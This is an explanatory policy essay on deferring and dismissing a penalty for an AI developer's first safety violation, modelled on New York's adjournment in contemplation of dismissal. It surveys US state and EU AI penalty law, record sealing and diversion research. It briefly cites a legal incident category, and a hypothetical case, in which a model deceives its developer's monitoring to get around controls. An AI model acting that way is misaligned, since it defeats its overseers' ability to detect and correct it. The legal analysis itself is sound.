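# Deferring the Penalty for an AI Developer's First Safety Violation, and the Records That Should Survive Dismissal

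## How an adjournment in contemplation of dismissal works

An adjournment in contemplation of dismissal (ACD) is a US criminal court order that suspends a minor case before any plea or trial and lets the charge lapse if nobody revives it within a set term. A regulator could in principle treat an AI developer's first serious safety breach the same way, deferring the penalty and dropping it if the company behaves well. Whether that would be wise, and which records of the breach should be kept afterwards, depends a good deal on how ACDs work.

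New York City's courts improvised the practice before the state legislature wrote it into section 170.55 of the Criminal Procedure Law. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, recounted that history in *Hollender v. Trump Vill. Coop., Inc* (1983). The practice was meant for small cases, such as quarrels within a family or between neighbours, usually with a defendant who was new to the criminal courts. The idea was to wait and see how the defendant behaved.

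ACDs are routine. According to the Bronx DA's *2025 Annual Data Report*, 74.2% of the cases closed in that borough in 2025 ended in a dismissal or an ACD, though the figure does not separate the two.

### From arraignment to dismissal

Suppose the police arrest a man with no criminal record for stealing a $90 jacket from a shop. Prosecutors charge him with petit larceny, a misdemeanour, and he appears before a judge for arraignment, the hearing where the court formally presents the charge. The judge can grant an ACD from then until he pleads guilty or his trial begins. Either side may ask for one if the other consents, and the judge may propose one if both consent, according to FindLaw's text of section 170.55, current to January 1, 2026. An ACD therefore needs the agreement of the judge, the prosecutor and the defendant.

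The section covers charges in the local criminal courts, meaning misdemeanours and lesser offences, but excludes most traffic cases against commercial drivers. The practice of reserving the order for first offenders comes from its purpose and from habit, not from the section's text.

An ACD comes before any guilty plea or trial, so there is no admission or verdict on the record, and the court never decides whether the man took the jacket.

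Say the prosecutor offers an ACD on March 2 and he accepts. The judge must release him without bail. The term is six months, or one year for a family offence. The judge may also attach conditions, and the statute has a list of them:

- an order of protection, which can require the defendant to keep away from a named person;
- dispute resolution, along with compliance with whatever award or settlement comes out of it;
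- community service, if the defendant agrees to the amount and it lasts no longer than the adjournment;
- classes on family violence, or on alcohol for some defendants under 21.

Defendants hear a blunter version in the courtroom. The transcript in *People v Guiyang Xu* (2021), a case in the Criminal Court of the City of New York, shows Judge David Kirschner telling the defendant to obey the law, avoid another arrest and "stay completely out of trouble".

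The man with the jacket gets the same speech and two days of community service. When the six months end at the start of September, nobody has applied to revive his case, and the law treats the charge as dismissed "in furtherance of justice". The statute doesn't require a closing hearing or a finding that he kept the conditions. A term therefore counts as clean if the prosecution raised no successful objection, even if the defendant kept shoplifting and wasn't caught.

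### How the prosecution can revive the case

At any time during the term, the prosecution may apply to restore the case to the court's calendar. The judge may restore it after deciding that dismissal "would not be in furtherance of justice", and the case then resumes from where it stopped. Until 1980, the judge had to restore the case whenever the prosecutor asked. Since then, prosecutors have had to give reasons.

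A case is ordinarily restored because the defendant broke a condition. In *People v Creecy (Channing)* (New York Appellate Term, Second Department, 2022), a man charged with threatening his then wife received an ACD in April 2019. Two months later, prosecutors applied to restore the case, alleging that he had failed to comply with a condition. The judge agreed in January 2020, and the man was convicted after a trial without a jury. Breaking the condition meant he lost the promise of dismissal, but the prosecution still had to prove the harassment beyond a reasonable doubt.

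A court can also restore a case when the defendant has not broken any conditions. In *People v Clark* (1983), a man accused of possessing stolen car parts obtained his ACD by producing receipts at arraignment. Prosecutors later found that the receipts did not match the parts. Nobody alleged that he had done anything wrong since the order, but Judge Maurice Brill restored the case, reasoning that the prosecution had consented based on suspect documents and could not be expected to authenticate every defendant's story first. This seems to me the most transferable of the New York rulings, because a regulator that defers a penalty based on a company's own account of an incident would also want to be able to reopen the case if that account became suspect.

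Prosecutors cannot use the standard to get out of a deal they regret. In *Xu*, the file was marked "A/CD", shorthand for a plea to a class A misdemeanour with a conditional discharge. The prosecutor standing in that day read it as "ACD" and offered one. His office noticed the mistake within hours and asked to restore the case, conceding that the defendant had not broken any of the ACD's terms. The Criminal Court refused because defendants should not suffer for the prosecution's mistakes.

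It is harder to say how often any of this happens. The defence lawyer behind the blog Simple Justice wrote in *Consequences Clarified* (2007) that an ACD rarely harms anyone later, even a client who gets into trouble again, because prosecutors pursue the new case and forget the old one. This is one practitioner's impression from nearly twenty years ago, unsupported by figures, but it is at least plausible because restoring a case takes an application, a reason and a prosecutor who remembers it.

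A legislature can also write a narrower trigger for reviving a case. New York has a separate ACD for certain cases that go to dispute resolution. Under *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 215.30* (Public.Law), a court may revive one of those cases within a year if the defendant has not paid an agreed fine, restitution or reparation, which is much easier to determine than what justice requires.

### Neither a conviction nor an acquittal

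Under Section 170.55, an ACD is not a conviction or an admission of guilt, and nobody may suffer a "disability or forfeiture" because of one. Once the charge is dismissed, the arrest and prosecution become a "nullity", and the defendant legally returns to his status before the arrest. Public.Law's *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 160.60* adds that the arrest cannot disqualify him from any lawful occupation and that, with some exceptions, nobody can require him to disclose it.

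Courts take the word "nullity" seriously. In *People v Anonymous* (2020), a judge had promised a defendant four years in prison if he stayed out of trouble before sentencing. A jury acquitted him of a new charge, but the judge unsealed the trial record, read his testimony, and gave him eight years. The New York Court of Appeals sent the case back for resentencing without the sealed record, holding that the law treats a case that ended in the defendant's favour as if it had never happened. The same sealing law also covers dismissals after an ACD.

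A dismissal after an adjournment in contemplation of dismissal (ACD) leaves the question of the defendant's guilt legally undecided. Joanne Hollender was 17 when security guards at a Brooklyn housing co-operative had her arrested for trespass in the complex where she lived. She accepted an ACD and later sued. The New York Court of Appeals let her false imprisonment claim stand because the defendants had to justify detaining her, and the ACD had not settled whether she was guilty or innocent. Her malicious prosecution claim failed because it required the criminal case to have ended in a way that indicated her innocence.

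The nullity does not extend to the underlying events either. The case closest to a regulator's position is the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Skyline Inn Corp. v. New York State Liquor Auth* (1978). The liquor authority had cancelled a restaurant company's licence. It had also refused to renew the licence, partly because one of the company's directors had been "arrested and indicted" on a charge that a court later dismissed. (The opinion does not mention an ACD.) The court ordered the authority to reconsider the renewal, holding that it could weigh independent evidence of what had happened on the premises but could not count the arrest and indictment. A regulator can therefore be barred from considering a dismissed accusation but still be free to use the evidence behind it. For an AI developer, that distinction could matter more than the dismissal, since most of what a regulator would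 want to remember about a safety breach is evidence of what happened.

### Diversion, deferred adjudication and company agreements

Several other arrangements also let a defendant avoid a conviction by behaving well for a while, and writers often confuse them. *Judicial Diversion and Deferred Adjudication* (2022), a national survey by the Collateral Consequences Resource Center, distinguishes two of them by who is in charge. In diversion, prosecutors decide who gets in and who has complied. Deferred adjudication is run by the courts, and the judge delays entering a conviction while the defendant completes probation or other conditions. A similar arrangement for companies is the deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), a contract in which prosecutors file a charge against a company and drop it after a set term if the company keeps its promises.

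| | Does the defendant admit guilt? | Who judges compliance? | What ends the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD (New York) | No | The court, if the prosecution applies | The term runs out and the law treats the charge as dismissed |
| Prosecutor-run diversion | Varies; some programmes require an admission of the facts | The prosecutor | The prosecutor declines to charge, or the charge is dismissed |
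| Deferred adjudication | Often, by a guilty plea | The court | The court vacates any plea and dismisses |
| Company DPA | Usually accepts a statement of facts, without a guilty plea | Prosecutors, as a rule | Prosecutors drop the charge |

Practice within each row varies. One example of diversion with an admission is DIVERT, a programme launched by prosecutors in Winnebago County, Illinois. *An Evaluation of the Winnebago County State's Attorney's Office Deferred Prosecution Program* describes prosecutor-led diversion as open to low-risk defendants who are willing to admit the facts behind the charge.

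The first column matters most when a defendant breaks the conditions. A defendant who violates an ACD goes to trial, as Creecy did, but one who has already pleaded guilty can be sentenced without a trial. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center quotes a Texas practitioner who says that someone on deferred adjudication for a serious burglary can fail a condition and, with limited due process, get the 50 years the prosecutor originally wanted. A plea can also have consequences after the case is dismissed. For example, federal immigration law can treat a diversion plea as a conviction even though the state court never entered one, and some states have dropped the plea requirement for that reason.

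Every state now offers some form of deferred adjudication, on the Center's 2022 count:

- 17 states make it broadly available;
- 18 restrict it by offence or prior record;
- 7 offer it only through specialised programmes, such as drug courts, or in other defined circumstances;
- 8 confine it to narrow categories such as first drug offences.

The Center's earlier survey, *Deferred adjudication* (2020), found two states without deferred adjudication, Kansas and Wisconsin, down from 13 in a 2018 edition. Some of that change probably comes from how states were counted, since the Center suspected that several of the 13 already had a scheme running through a drug court. The categories are also loose. The 2022 survey lists New York's ACD as an example of deferred adjudication, even though it involves no plea, and then places New York among the seven states with specialised programmes.

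### Dismissing the case and clearing the record are separate acts

A dismissal ends the prosecution but does not by itself affect the fingerprints, the police report or the court file. Those records have to be dealt with separately, and most of the argument over deferral for AI developers is about this second step.

Sealing a record usually means closing it to the public without destroying it. Expungement usually means deleting the record or treating it in law as if it had never existed. But states define both terms for themselves, as the advocacy group Alliance for Safety and Justice notes in *Case Closed* (2026). In Kentucky, expungement requires agencies to remove the record from their computer systems and tell anyone who asks that no record exists. In Indiana, expunged records may not be destroyed, and courts and criminal justice agencies can still consult them.

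New York normally seals the records of a case when it is dismissed. Under section 160.50 of the Criminal Procedure Law (text on FindLaw), the court clerk notifies the state's criminal records agency and the police, who must generally destroy or return the defendant's photographs and fingerprints. The court, police and prosecutors keep their papers, but nobody else can see them outside a short list of exceptions. The man with the jacket does not have to ask for sealing. According to the state court system's guide, *Sealed Records*, cases like his will not appear on most criminal record searches.

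Even in New York, a case can be dismissed without its record being sealed. A prosecutor who gives five days' notice can argue that the interests of justice require the record to stay open, and the judge can raise the point unprompted. Before 1991, sealing required a separate court order, according to a decision that FindLaw carries. In *People v Ricci* (1980), which Counsel Stack reproduces, two defendants had signed away the sealing of their records and the return of their fingerprints in exchange for their ACDs.

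Sealing also doesn't protect a defendant while the term is running. The Legal Aid Society, which represents low-income New Yorkers, sued a state agency that was counting pending ACDs against people applying for licences to work. In a February 2021 settlement, the agency agreed to grant licences while an ACD was pending.

Elsewhere, the gap between dismissal and sealing can last for years. Some states seal a dismissed case automatically or when it closes, but others make the person petition a court. The harder petitions can involve waiting periods, filing fees and contested hearings, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *National maps on expungement, pardoning, and voting rights restoration*. In Texas, people charged with felonies must wait five years after deferred adjudication before they can ask a court to seal the record. Idaho, Iowa and Wyoming did not allow sealing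 after deferred adjudication when the Center surveyed them in 2022.

The delay can hurt individuals. The Alliance for Safety and Justice cites research that links an uncleared felony charge, even without a conviction, to employment rates 8 to 11% lower, an effect that lasts for years. Whether an old accusation hurts a company in a comparable way is a separate question, but a legislature that lets a regulator drop the penalty for a first breach faces the same legal choice about what happens to the file.

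## What AI developers can be penalised for now, and how a deferral would fit

A regulator can defer only a penalty that it could otherwise seek. In the United States, the penalties for developers of the most powerful AI models are new, and they are small relative to the companies' revenues. California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Illinois's SB 315. The European Union's AI Act also regulates these models and allows far larger fines.

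### What counts as a violation in the three states

The state laws share most of their wording. They cover frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

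Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California can penalise a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
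- fails to follow its own framework.

New York has the same list. Illinois adds a fifth violation: failing to have an independent auditor check the company's compliance. These audits become compulsory in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the main penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

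These laws do not penalise a dangerous incident in itself. A developer that lost control of a model would face no penalty under them if it had followed its framework and reported the event on time. In practice, a "first serious safety breach" therefore means a late report, a misleading statement or a failure to keep a commitment in the company's own framework.

The laws depend on companies reporting incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the state checks what they disclose. If the state never hears about an incident, it has little to check.

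California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth kind doesn't require any harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could quite easily persuade itself that it didn't need to report an incident of this kind.

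| | Maximum penalty | Time limit for reporting an incident | Who can seek the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 15 days | State attorney general |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 72 hours | State attorney general |
| Illinois | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 72 hours | State attorney general |
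| European Union | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | "Without undue delay" | European Commission |

The state figures are maximums. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) puts "not to exceed" before both amounts and sets no minimum, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* describes the fines as "starting at $1 million". The amount depends on how severe the violation was. An attorney general could therefore seek a very small penalty, or not sue at all, without any new law.

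A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face it. Legislators had considered much larger penalties. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's original caps were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the legislature cut both by nine-tenths in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Each time the amounts fell, the maximum for later violations remained three times the maximum for a first. At the signing of the Illinois law, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to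 Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

The agency that receives incident reports cannot always sue. New York developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, the office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who alone can seek the million-dollar penalties. The office can impose only smaller penalties, such as $1,000 a day for a missing registration filing. California developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which cannot sue either. Illinois developers report to both an emergency management agency and the attorney general. In New York and California, a deferral would therefore require the agency monitoring the company to cooperate with a lawyer in another office, who would decide whether to revive the case.

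### Fines in the European Union

Article 101 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models. The power took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it can then impose a fine for any of these failures:

- breaking the Act's duties;
- withholding requested information or supplying misleading answers;
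- refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate;
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested.

The duties are broader than those in the American states. For example, every provider must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, roughly a hundred times New York's higher cap.

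Article 101 has no separate cap for a first breach. The Commission sets the fine based on the infringement's seriousness, nature and duration. A deferred first case could influence a later fine through that assessment, but it could not change which cap applies, whereas in New York it might.

### Federal bills

Congress has not enacted a federal equivalent. The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with five cosponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23, 2026, and lists no later action. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could enforce it. If each late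 day counted, a report filed six days late could cost $6 million, twice what New York could seek for a repeat violation.

Senators were discussing a different approach in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. Democrats have since proposed their own plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and a Senate framework for catastrophic risks.

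If Congress displaced the RAISE Act during a deferral, New York's attorney general might have no claim left to revive, and the company could ignore the remaining conditions at little risk. A successful challenge by federal agencies could have the same effect. Davis Wright Tremaine points to an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws, and considers New York's and California's likely targets.

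### Existing ways to postpone or replace a penalty

AI law already has a few devices that resemble deferral. None of them works quite like an ACD.

The closest European equivalent to a deferral is in Article 93 of the AI Act. Before ordering a provider to act on a model, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with it. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider then avoids an order, and the Commission gets enforceable commitments without proving a breach.

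Unlike an ACD, the arrangement has no fixed term, and the case closes as soon as the Commission accepts the commitments. It also deals with future risk. A company that had reported an incident late could promise better safeguards, but Article 93 doesn't say what happens to the fine for the late report. Article 101 only requires the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets a fine.

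The weak point of Article 93 is that it has no clause expressly allowing the Commission to reopen a case. Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, which sets out a similar procedure in EU competition law, allows reopening if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts change materially or if the company supplied misleading information. A New York court can also restore an ACD that rested on suspect documents, as in *People v Clark*. Under Article 93, the Commission would have to rely on its general powers, such as fining a provider for misleading answers.

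Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, the attorney general must send a company written notice of a violation and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general cannot sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation and sends a written statement with supporting documents, including an account of how it changed its policies to prevent a repeat. The Act covers such things as AI systems built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and has no counterpart to the frontier reporting duties.

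The Texas cure period binds the attorney general, whereas an ACD needs the prosecutor's consent. The cure period isn't limited to first offenders, and no period of good behaviour follows it, although a company that breaks its written statement can face a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000. The harder problem for frontier AI is that some violations can't be cured. A developer can correct a misleading statement or publish a missing document, but it can't meet a 72-hour reporting deadline that has already passed. Texas sets penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for violations that a court considers incurable. The penalty sections of the California, New York and Illinois laws contain no cure period.

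Utah can agree to leniency before anything has gone wrong. Under its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, a company testing an AI product can negotiate a temporary "regulatory mitigation" agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The agreement can give the company time to fix problems before any penalty, reduce its fines while it takes part, and specify when it must compensate users. A deferral is also temporary, but the company earns that leniency by behaving well after a breach, whereas Utah grants it in exchange for learning about a new product.

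### A deferral, step by step

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large frontier developer have enough evidence to believe that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary work. The event is serious enough to count as a critical safety incident, so a report is due in New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. The company's lawyers argue over the definition for several days and file the report on March 10, which is late in New York and Illinois but within California's 15 days.

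New York's attorney general would begin by alleging that the company broke a specific duty, and would name the incident and the deadline. The attorney general could do this by filing a civil case and asking the judge to pause it, which is closer to an ACD, or by writing to the company and negotiating before filing anything. Negotiating first is quicker and more private, but no judge would be involved.

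The two sides would then agree on the facts. An ACD doesn't require this, but a company deferral would be hard to run without it, because New York's 72-hour clock starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The company might say that the clock started on March 5, when its lawyers finished their analysis. An agreed statement would fix the start at 9 a.m. on March 1, list who knew what, and preserve the logs. The company could agree to it without admitting that it broke the law. The agreement should also let the attorney general reopen the case if any of the facts prove false.

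As conditions of the deferral, the company would promise to report future incidents on time, and might also agree to let an outside specialist review its incident log every quarter. New York could add an independent audit, which Illinois requires but the RAISE Act doesn't. If the conditions cost more than the $1 million maximum penalty for this violation, the company might prefer to pay the penalty, unless it cared a great deal about publicity or about having a first violation on its record.

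The parties would also have to choose a term. The ordinary ACD lasts six months, but critical safety incidents may be rare, so a developer could have none to report in that time. A year or two would be more informative, particularly if the conditions included practice drills.

A longer term may outlast the time limit for suing. Under section 214 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules, the state generally has three years to sue for a statutory penalty, so the claim over the March 2027 report would expire in March 2030. Section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure gives the state only one year for many penalty claims, and SB 53 has no time limit of its own. If that one-year limit applied, a California claim could expire before a twelve-month deferral ended, and the attorney general could not revive it. The usual solution is a tolling agreement, in which the company agrees that the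 time limit will not run during the term.

If the company broke a condition, the attorney general would give notice, hear its explanation and then file or resume the suit. The company could still contest the violation in court, though the agreed facts would leave it less to dispute. If the term ended with no breach known to the state, the attorney general would release the claim in writing or ask the court to dismiss the case.

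### What a settlement can and cannot do

New York's attorney general could take nearly all of those steps now. Section 63(15) of the state's Executive Law lets the office accept an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop an unlawful practice, in any matter where it could bring a civil action. The RAISE Act authorises the office to bring such an action.

An assurance also has more force than an ACD. If the company breaks it, evidence of the breach is *prima facie* proof that the company violated the underlying law, which suffices unless the company rebuts it. When Channing Creecy's ACD failed, the prosecution still had to prove its whole case.

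Other parts of the ACD would need a statute:

- **A legal nullity.** Two parties can agree on how they will treat a closed case, but they cannot make it disappear for everyone else. New York's deferral would not stop Illinois from suing over the same late report. Section 170.55, the source of the nullity rule for ACDs, applies to criminal cases, so it doesn't help a company facing a civil penalty.
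- **Closing the file.** The Department of Financial Services would hold the incident report whatever the attorney general had promised. A private agreement cannot override a state agency's legal duties to keep or release its records.
- **A lasting limit of one deferral per company.** An attorney general could adopt this as a policy, and the next one could abandon it.
- **A judge's control over revival.** Under a settlement made before any suit, the attorney general decides when to go to court. A legislature could require a judge to approve the revival first, as in an ACD.

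New York's new office might fill some of these gaps by regulation, because S. 8828 lets it adopt rules to implement the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California, where the agency responsible for SB 53 has no broad rule-making power. But New York's office doesn't bring the million-dollar cases, and a court hearing one might not accept the office's view of how to count violations.

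### The second missed deadline

Suppose the developer signs its New York deferral in June 2027, meets every condition, and has the case dismissed in June 2028. In 2029 it misses the 72-hour deadline again, and this time the attorney general sues. The maximum penalty depends on whether the 2027 failure still counts as a first violation.

| What happens to the 2027 case | Maximum for 2027 | Maximum for 2029 | Total |
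|---|---|---|---|
| The state penalises it | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| The state defers and dismisses it, and it counts as a first violation | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |
| The state defers and dismisses it, and it does not count | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

The RAISE Act does not define "violation", though its definitions section covers sixteen other terms. Section 1427 sets one cap for "a first violation" and another for each "subsequent violation" without specifying whether a court must have found the first one. The Act has no rule for settled or dismissed cases, and no period after which an old violation stops counting. Illinois's penalty section, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, has the same gap.

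The wording slightly favours the $3 million cap. Section 1427 penalises conduct, such as failing to report an incident, and the company failed to report on time in 2027 whether or not anyone sued. On that reading, the attorney general could prove the old failure in the 2029 case and ask for the higher maximum. The *Skyline Inn* decision similarly allowed New York's liquor authority to use the evidence behind a dismissed charge.

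The company could reasonably argue that no court ever found a violation in 2027, and that it gave up its chance to contest one in return for a dismissal. Courts also tend to read penalty laws narrowly when the wording is unclear. If the attorney general had released every claim arising from the 2027 incident, the company could add that tripling the cap would collect on a claim the state had given up.

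One incident might produce both a first and a subsequent violation. A framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a company that reports an incident late may also have broken its framework. If a court counted these as two violations in sequence, the maximum penalty for March 2027 alone would be $4 million. A deferral agreement would therefore need to cover every violation arising from the incident and specify whether they count as one.

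The agreement could also settle in advance how a violation in 2029 would be treated. If the attorney general promised not to count the dismissed case as a first violation, the office could ask for no more than $1 million for the next one. The company could instead agree that the 2027 failure would count, but that promise would be less secure. If a court decided that section 1427 required an earlier judgment, the parties could not raise the statutory maximum by contract. A judgment entered with the company's consent would be safer for the state, but it would include the formal finding that the company had hoped to avoid by accepting the deferral.

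The same dispute would matter much less in California, where SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million for every violation, whether first or repeat. An earlier case could affect only how severe the court thought the new one was. New York and Illinois would need to amend their laws to settle the question. From January 2028, New York's office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with any changes it recommends to the Act, so it could propose a counting rule before a case like this one reaches court.

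## The case for deferring the penalty and clearing the record

Supporters of clearing the record after a deferral argue that someone can be held accountable for a first offence without having it on their record for life. They developed this argument for individuals accused of crimes, and its most carefully considered version is in the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (2017), a set of model sentencing laws that state legislatures can borrow from.

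The institute recommends deferral when the state could prove its case, the person is culpable enough to answer for it, and neither justice nor public safety requires "the stigma and collateral consequences" of a conviction. Collateral consequences are effects of a conviction that aren't part of the sentence, such as losing a professional licence or, for a non-citizen, being deported. The person must still meet conditions, such as repaying the victim or finishing a treatment programme. If he does, the case ends permanently without a conviction. After a court-run deferral, the institute also wants him restored as far as possible to "the legal and social position of someone who has never been charged".

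Clearing the record completely also gives a defendant a reason to meet the conditions. If he expects the old charge to stay on his record whatever he does, he gains less by complying and has less of a reputation to protect afterwards.

The institute would let prosecutors defer a case only if they expect to have enough evidence to convict. Otherwise they could impose conditions on people they could never have convicted. Similarly, an attorney general who wasn't sure when New York's 72-hour period had started might offer an AI developer a deferral in a case the state would lose, and the developer might accept to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

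However, the institute did not recommend that states expunge the records of arrests and charges. Its drafters called hiding a past arrest difficult and "perhaps inadvisable" when so many records are electronic. They also worried that people who denied an arrest, as an expungement law allowed, would often look like liars. They pointed to a certificate restoring the person's rights as an alternative. Deleting a developer's file would therefore go further than the institute recommended.

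### First-time felony defendants in Harris County

The best evidence that a second chance changes behaviour comes from Harris County, in the Houston area of Texas. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, tracked people there for ten years after their first felony charge, and some for twenty.

Judges and prosecutors give diversion to defendants they expect to behave, and those defendants would probably have done better anyway. The two economists therefore couldn't measure the effect of diversion just by comparing people who got it with people who didn't. They needed changes in the use of diversion that were unrelated to the defendants, and they found two in Harris County.

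The first came from a badly drafted law. Texas rewrote its penal code for offences committed from September 1, 1994, and required probation before prison for the lowest-level drug and property felonies. Someone who broke a diversion agreement now faced only a second round of probation, so prosecutors thought diversion had lost its threat and offered it less. The share of these defendants who got diversion fell abruptly by 24 percentage points.

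The second followed a local vote on November 6, 2007, when county voters unexpectedly refused, by 50.6% to 49.4%, to pay for a bigger jail. Some commentators had blamed the courts for overfilling the old one. Right after the vote, diversion of low-risk first-time defendants rose by 18 percentage points, from less than half of cases to roughly 65%.

A regression discontinuity design compares people on either side of cut-offs like these. Defendants charged in late August 1994 were much like those charged in early September, apart from their odds of diversion. If the September group later committed more crime, the fall in diversion is the likely cause. The economists fitted one trend line to the cases before each date and another to the cases after it, then measured the gap between the lines at that date.

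They also had to scale up the gap, because each change affected only some defendants. If a change raises the diversion rate by 20 percentage points and reoffending falls by 5 points, diversion must have cut reoffending by 25 points (5 divided by 0.20) among the people diverted because of the change.

The method fails if the two groups differ in some other way. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel found no jump at either date in the number of cases or in defendants' age, sex, race or misdemeanour history. Other felony defendants, who weren't the target of either change, behaved no differently afterwards.

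| Estimated effect of diversion over ten years | 1994 group | 2007 group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any new conviction | 31 points lower | 26 points lower |
| New convictions per person | 1.6 fewer | 1.7 fewer |
| Quarterly employment rate | 18 points higher | 15 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Total earnings | $85,365 higher | $41,437 higher (not statistically significant) |

Diversion roughly halved the chance of another conviction. Averaged across the two groups, it also raised employment by nearly 50%, from 13.6 to 20.2 quarters in work out of 40. The employment estimates for the 1994 and 2007 groups are close, but the 1994 result is firmer. For the 1994 group, the benefits were still growing after twenty years. The people most likely to reoffend, typically young Black men with a misdemeanour record, gained the most.

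Mueller-Smith and Schnepel think diversion helped mainly by sparing people the stigma of a felony conviction. In 1994, the borderline defendants got probation with or without diversion, so the conviction was the main difference between them. Diverted people also seem to have found more work in industries that hire few people with felony records, such as retail, finance and health care. Repeat offenders, who already had a record, did not show the same gains, but the estimates for them are too imprecise to rely on heavily.

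Fear could also have played a part, since a Texas judge can sentence someone for the original offence if they break a deferral agreement. But completed agreements lasted less than three years on average, and the effects lasted much longer. In 2007, about 40% of the diversions were outright dismissals, which left no case to revive, and the economists could not detect a difference between the effects of dismissals and deferrals. If there was no difference, avoiding the conviction mattered more than the threat of a sentence.

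The study is weaker evidence for clearing the record than it first looks. The Texas defendants avoided a conviction, but their deferrals still appeared on official background checks, which became easy to run online in 2004, and anyone asked directly about a deferral had to admit it. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel conclude that making a conviction less visible is not a close substitute for avoiding it, citing disappointing results from laws that stop employers asking about criminal history on application forms. Their results support dismissing a first case, but leave open whether the state should then delete the file.

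### Minor offences in Boston

*Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021), a study of less serious charges, comes closer to testing the effect of the record itself. It uses the district attorney's files from Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. If a prosecutor there drops a misdemeanour charge before the clerk reads it out at arraignment, it never enters the state's criminal records database. Otherwise the charge goes on record, even if the defendant is not convicted.

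Some prosecutors on arraignment duty were more lenient than others, and the office scheduled them by availability, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random. The researchers used that variation to estimate how not being prosecuted affected borderline defendants, the roughly 10% whose outcome depended on which prosecutor they got. For a nonviolent offence, not prosecuting cut the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53%, and the number of new complaints by 60%. For defendants with no criminal record, the chance fell by 81%. Those who already had a record showed no clear benefit.

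The office had not recorded the arraigning prosecutor in 67% of otherwise eligible cases, but the results were similar when the researchers filled in the likely names from other cases in the same court that day or week. They also found similar effects after a new district attorney adopted a presumption against prosecuting these offences.

Agan and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the record of the charge. People with a clean record have something to protect, and they lose it as soon as they are prosecuted. This finding supports clearing records more strongly than the Texas study does, because the accusation alone seems to cause the harm. However, the Boston defendants had no conditions to meet or term to complete, so the study didn't test a deferral.

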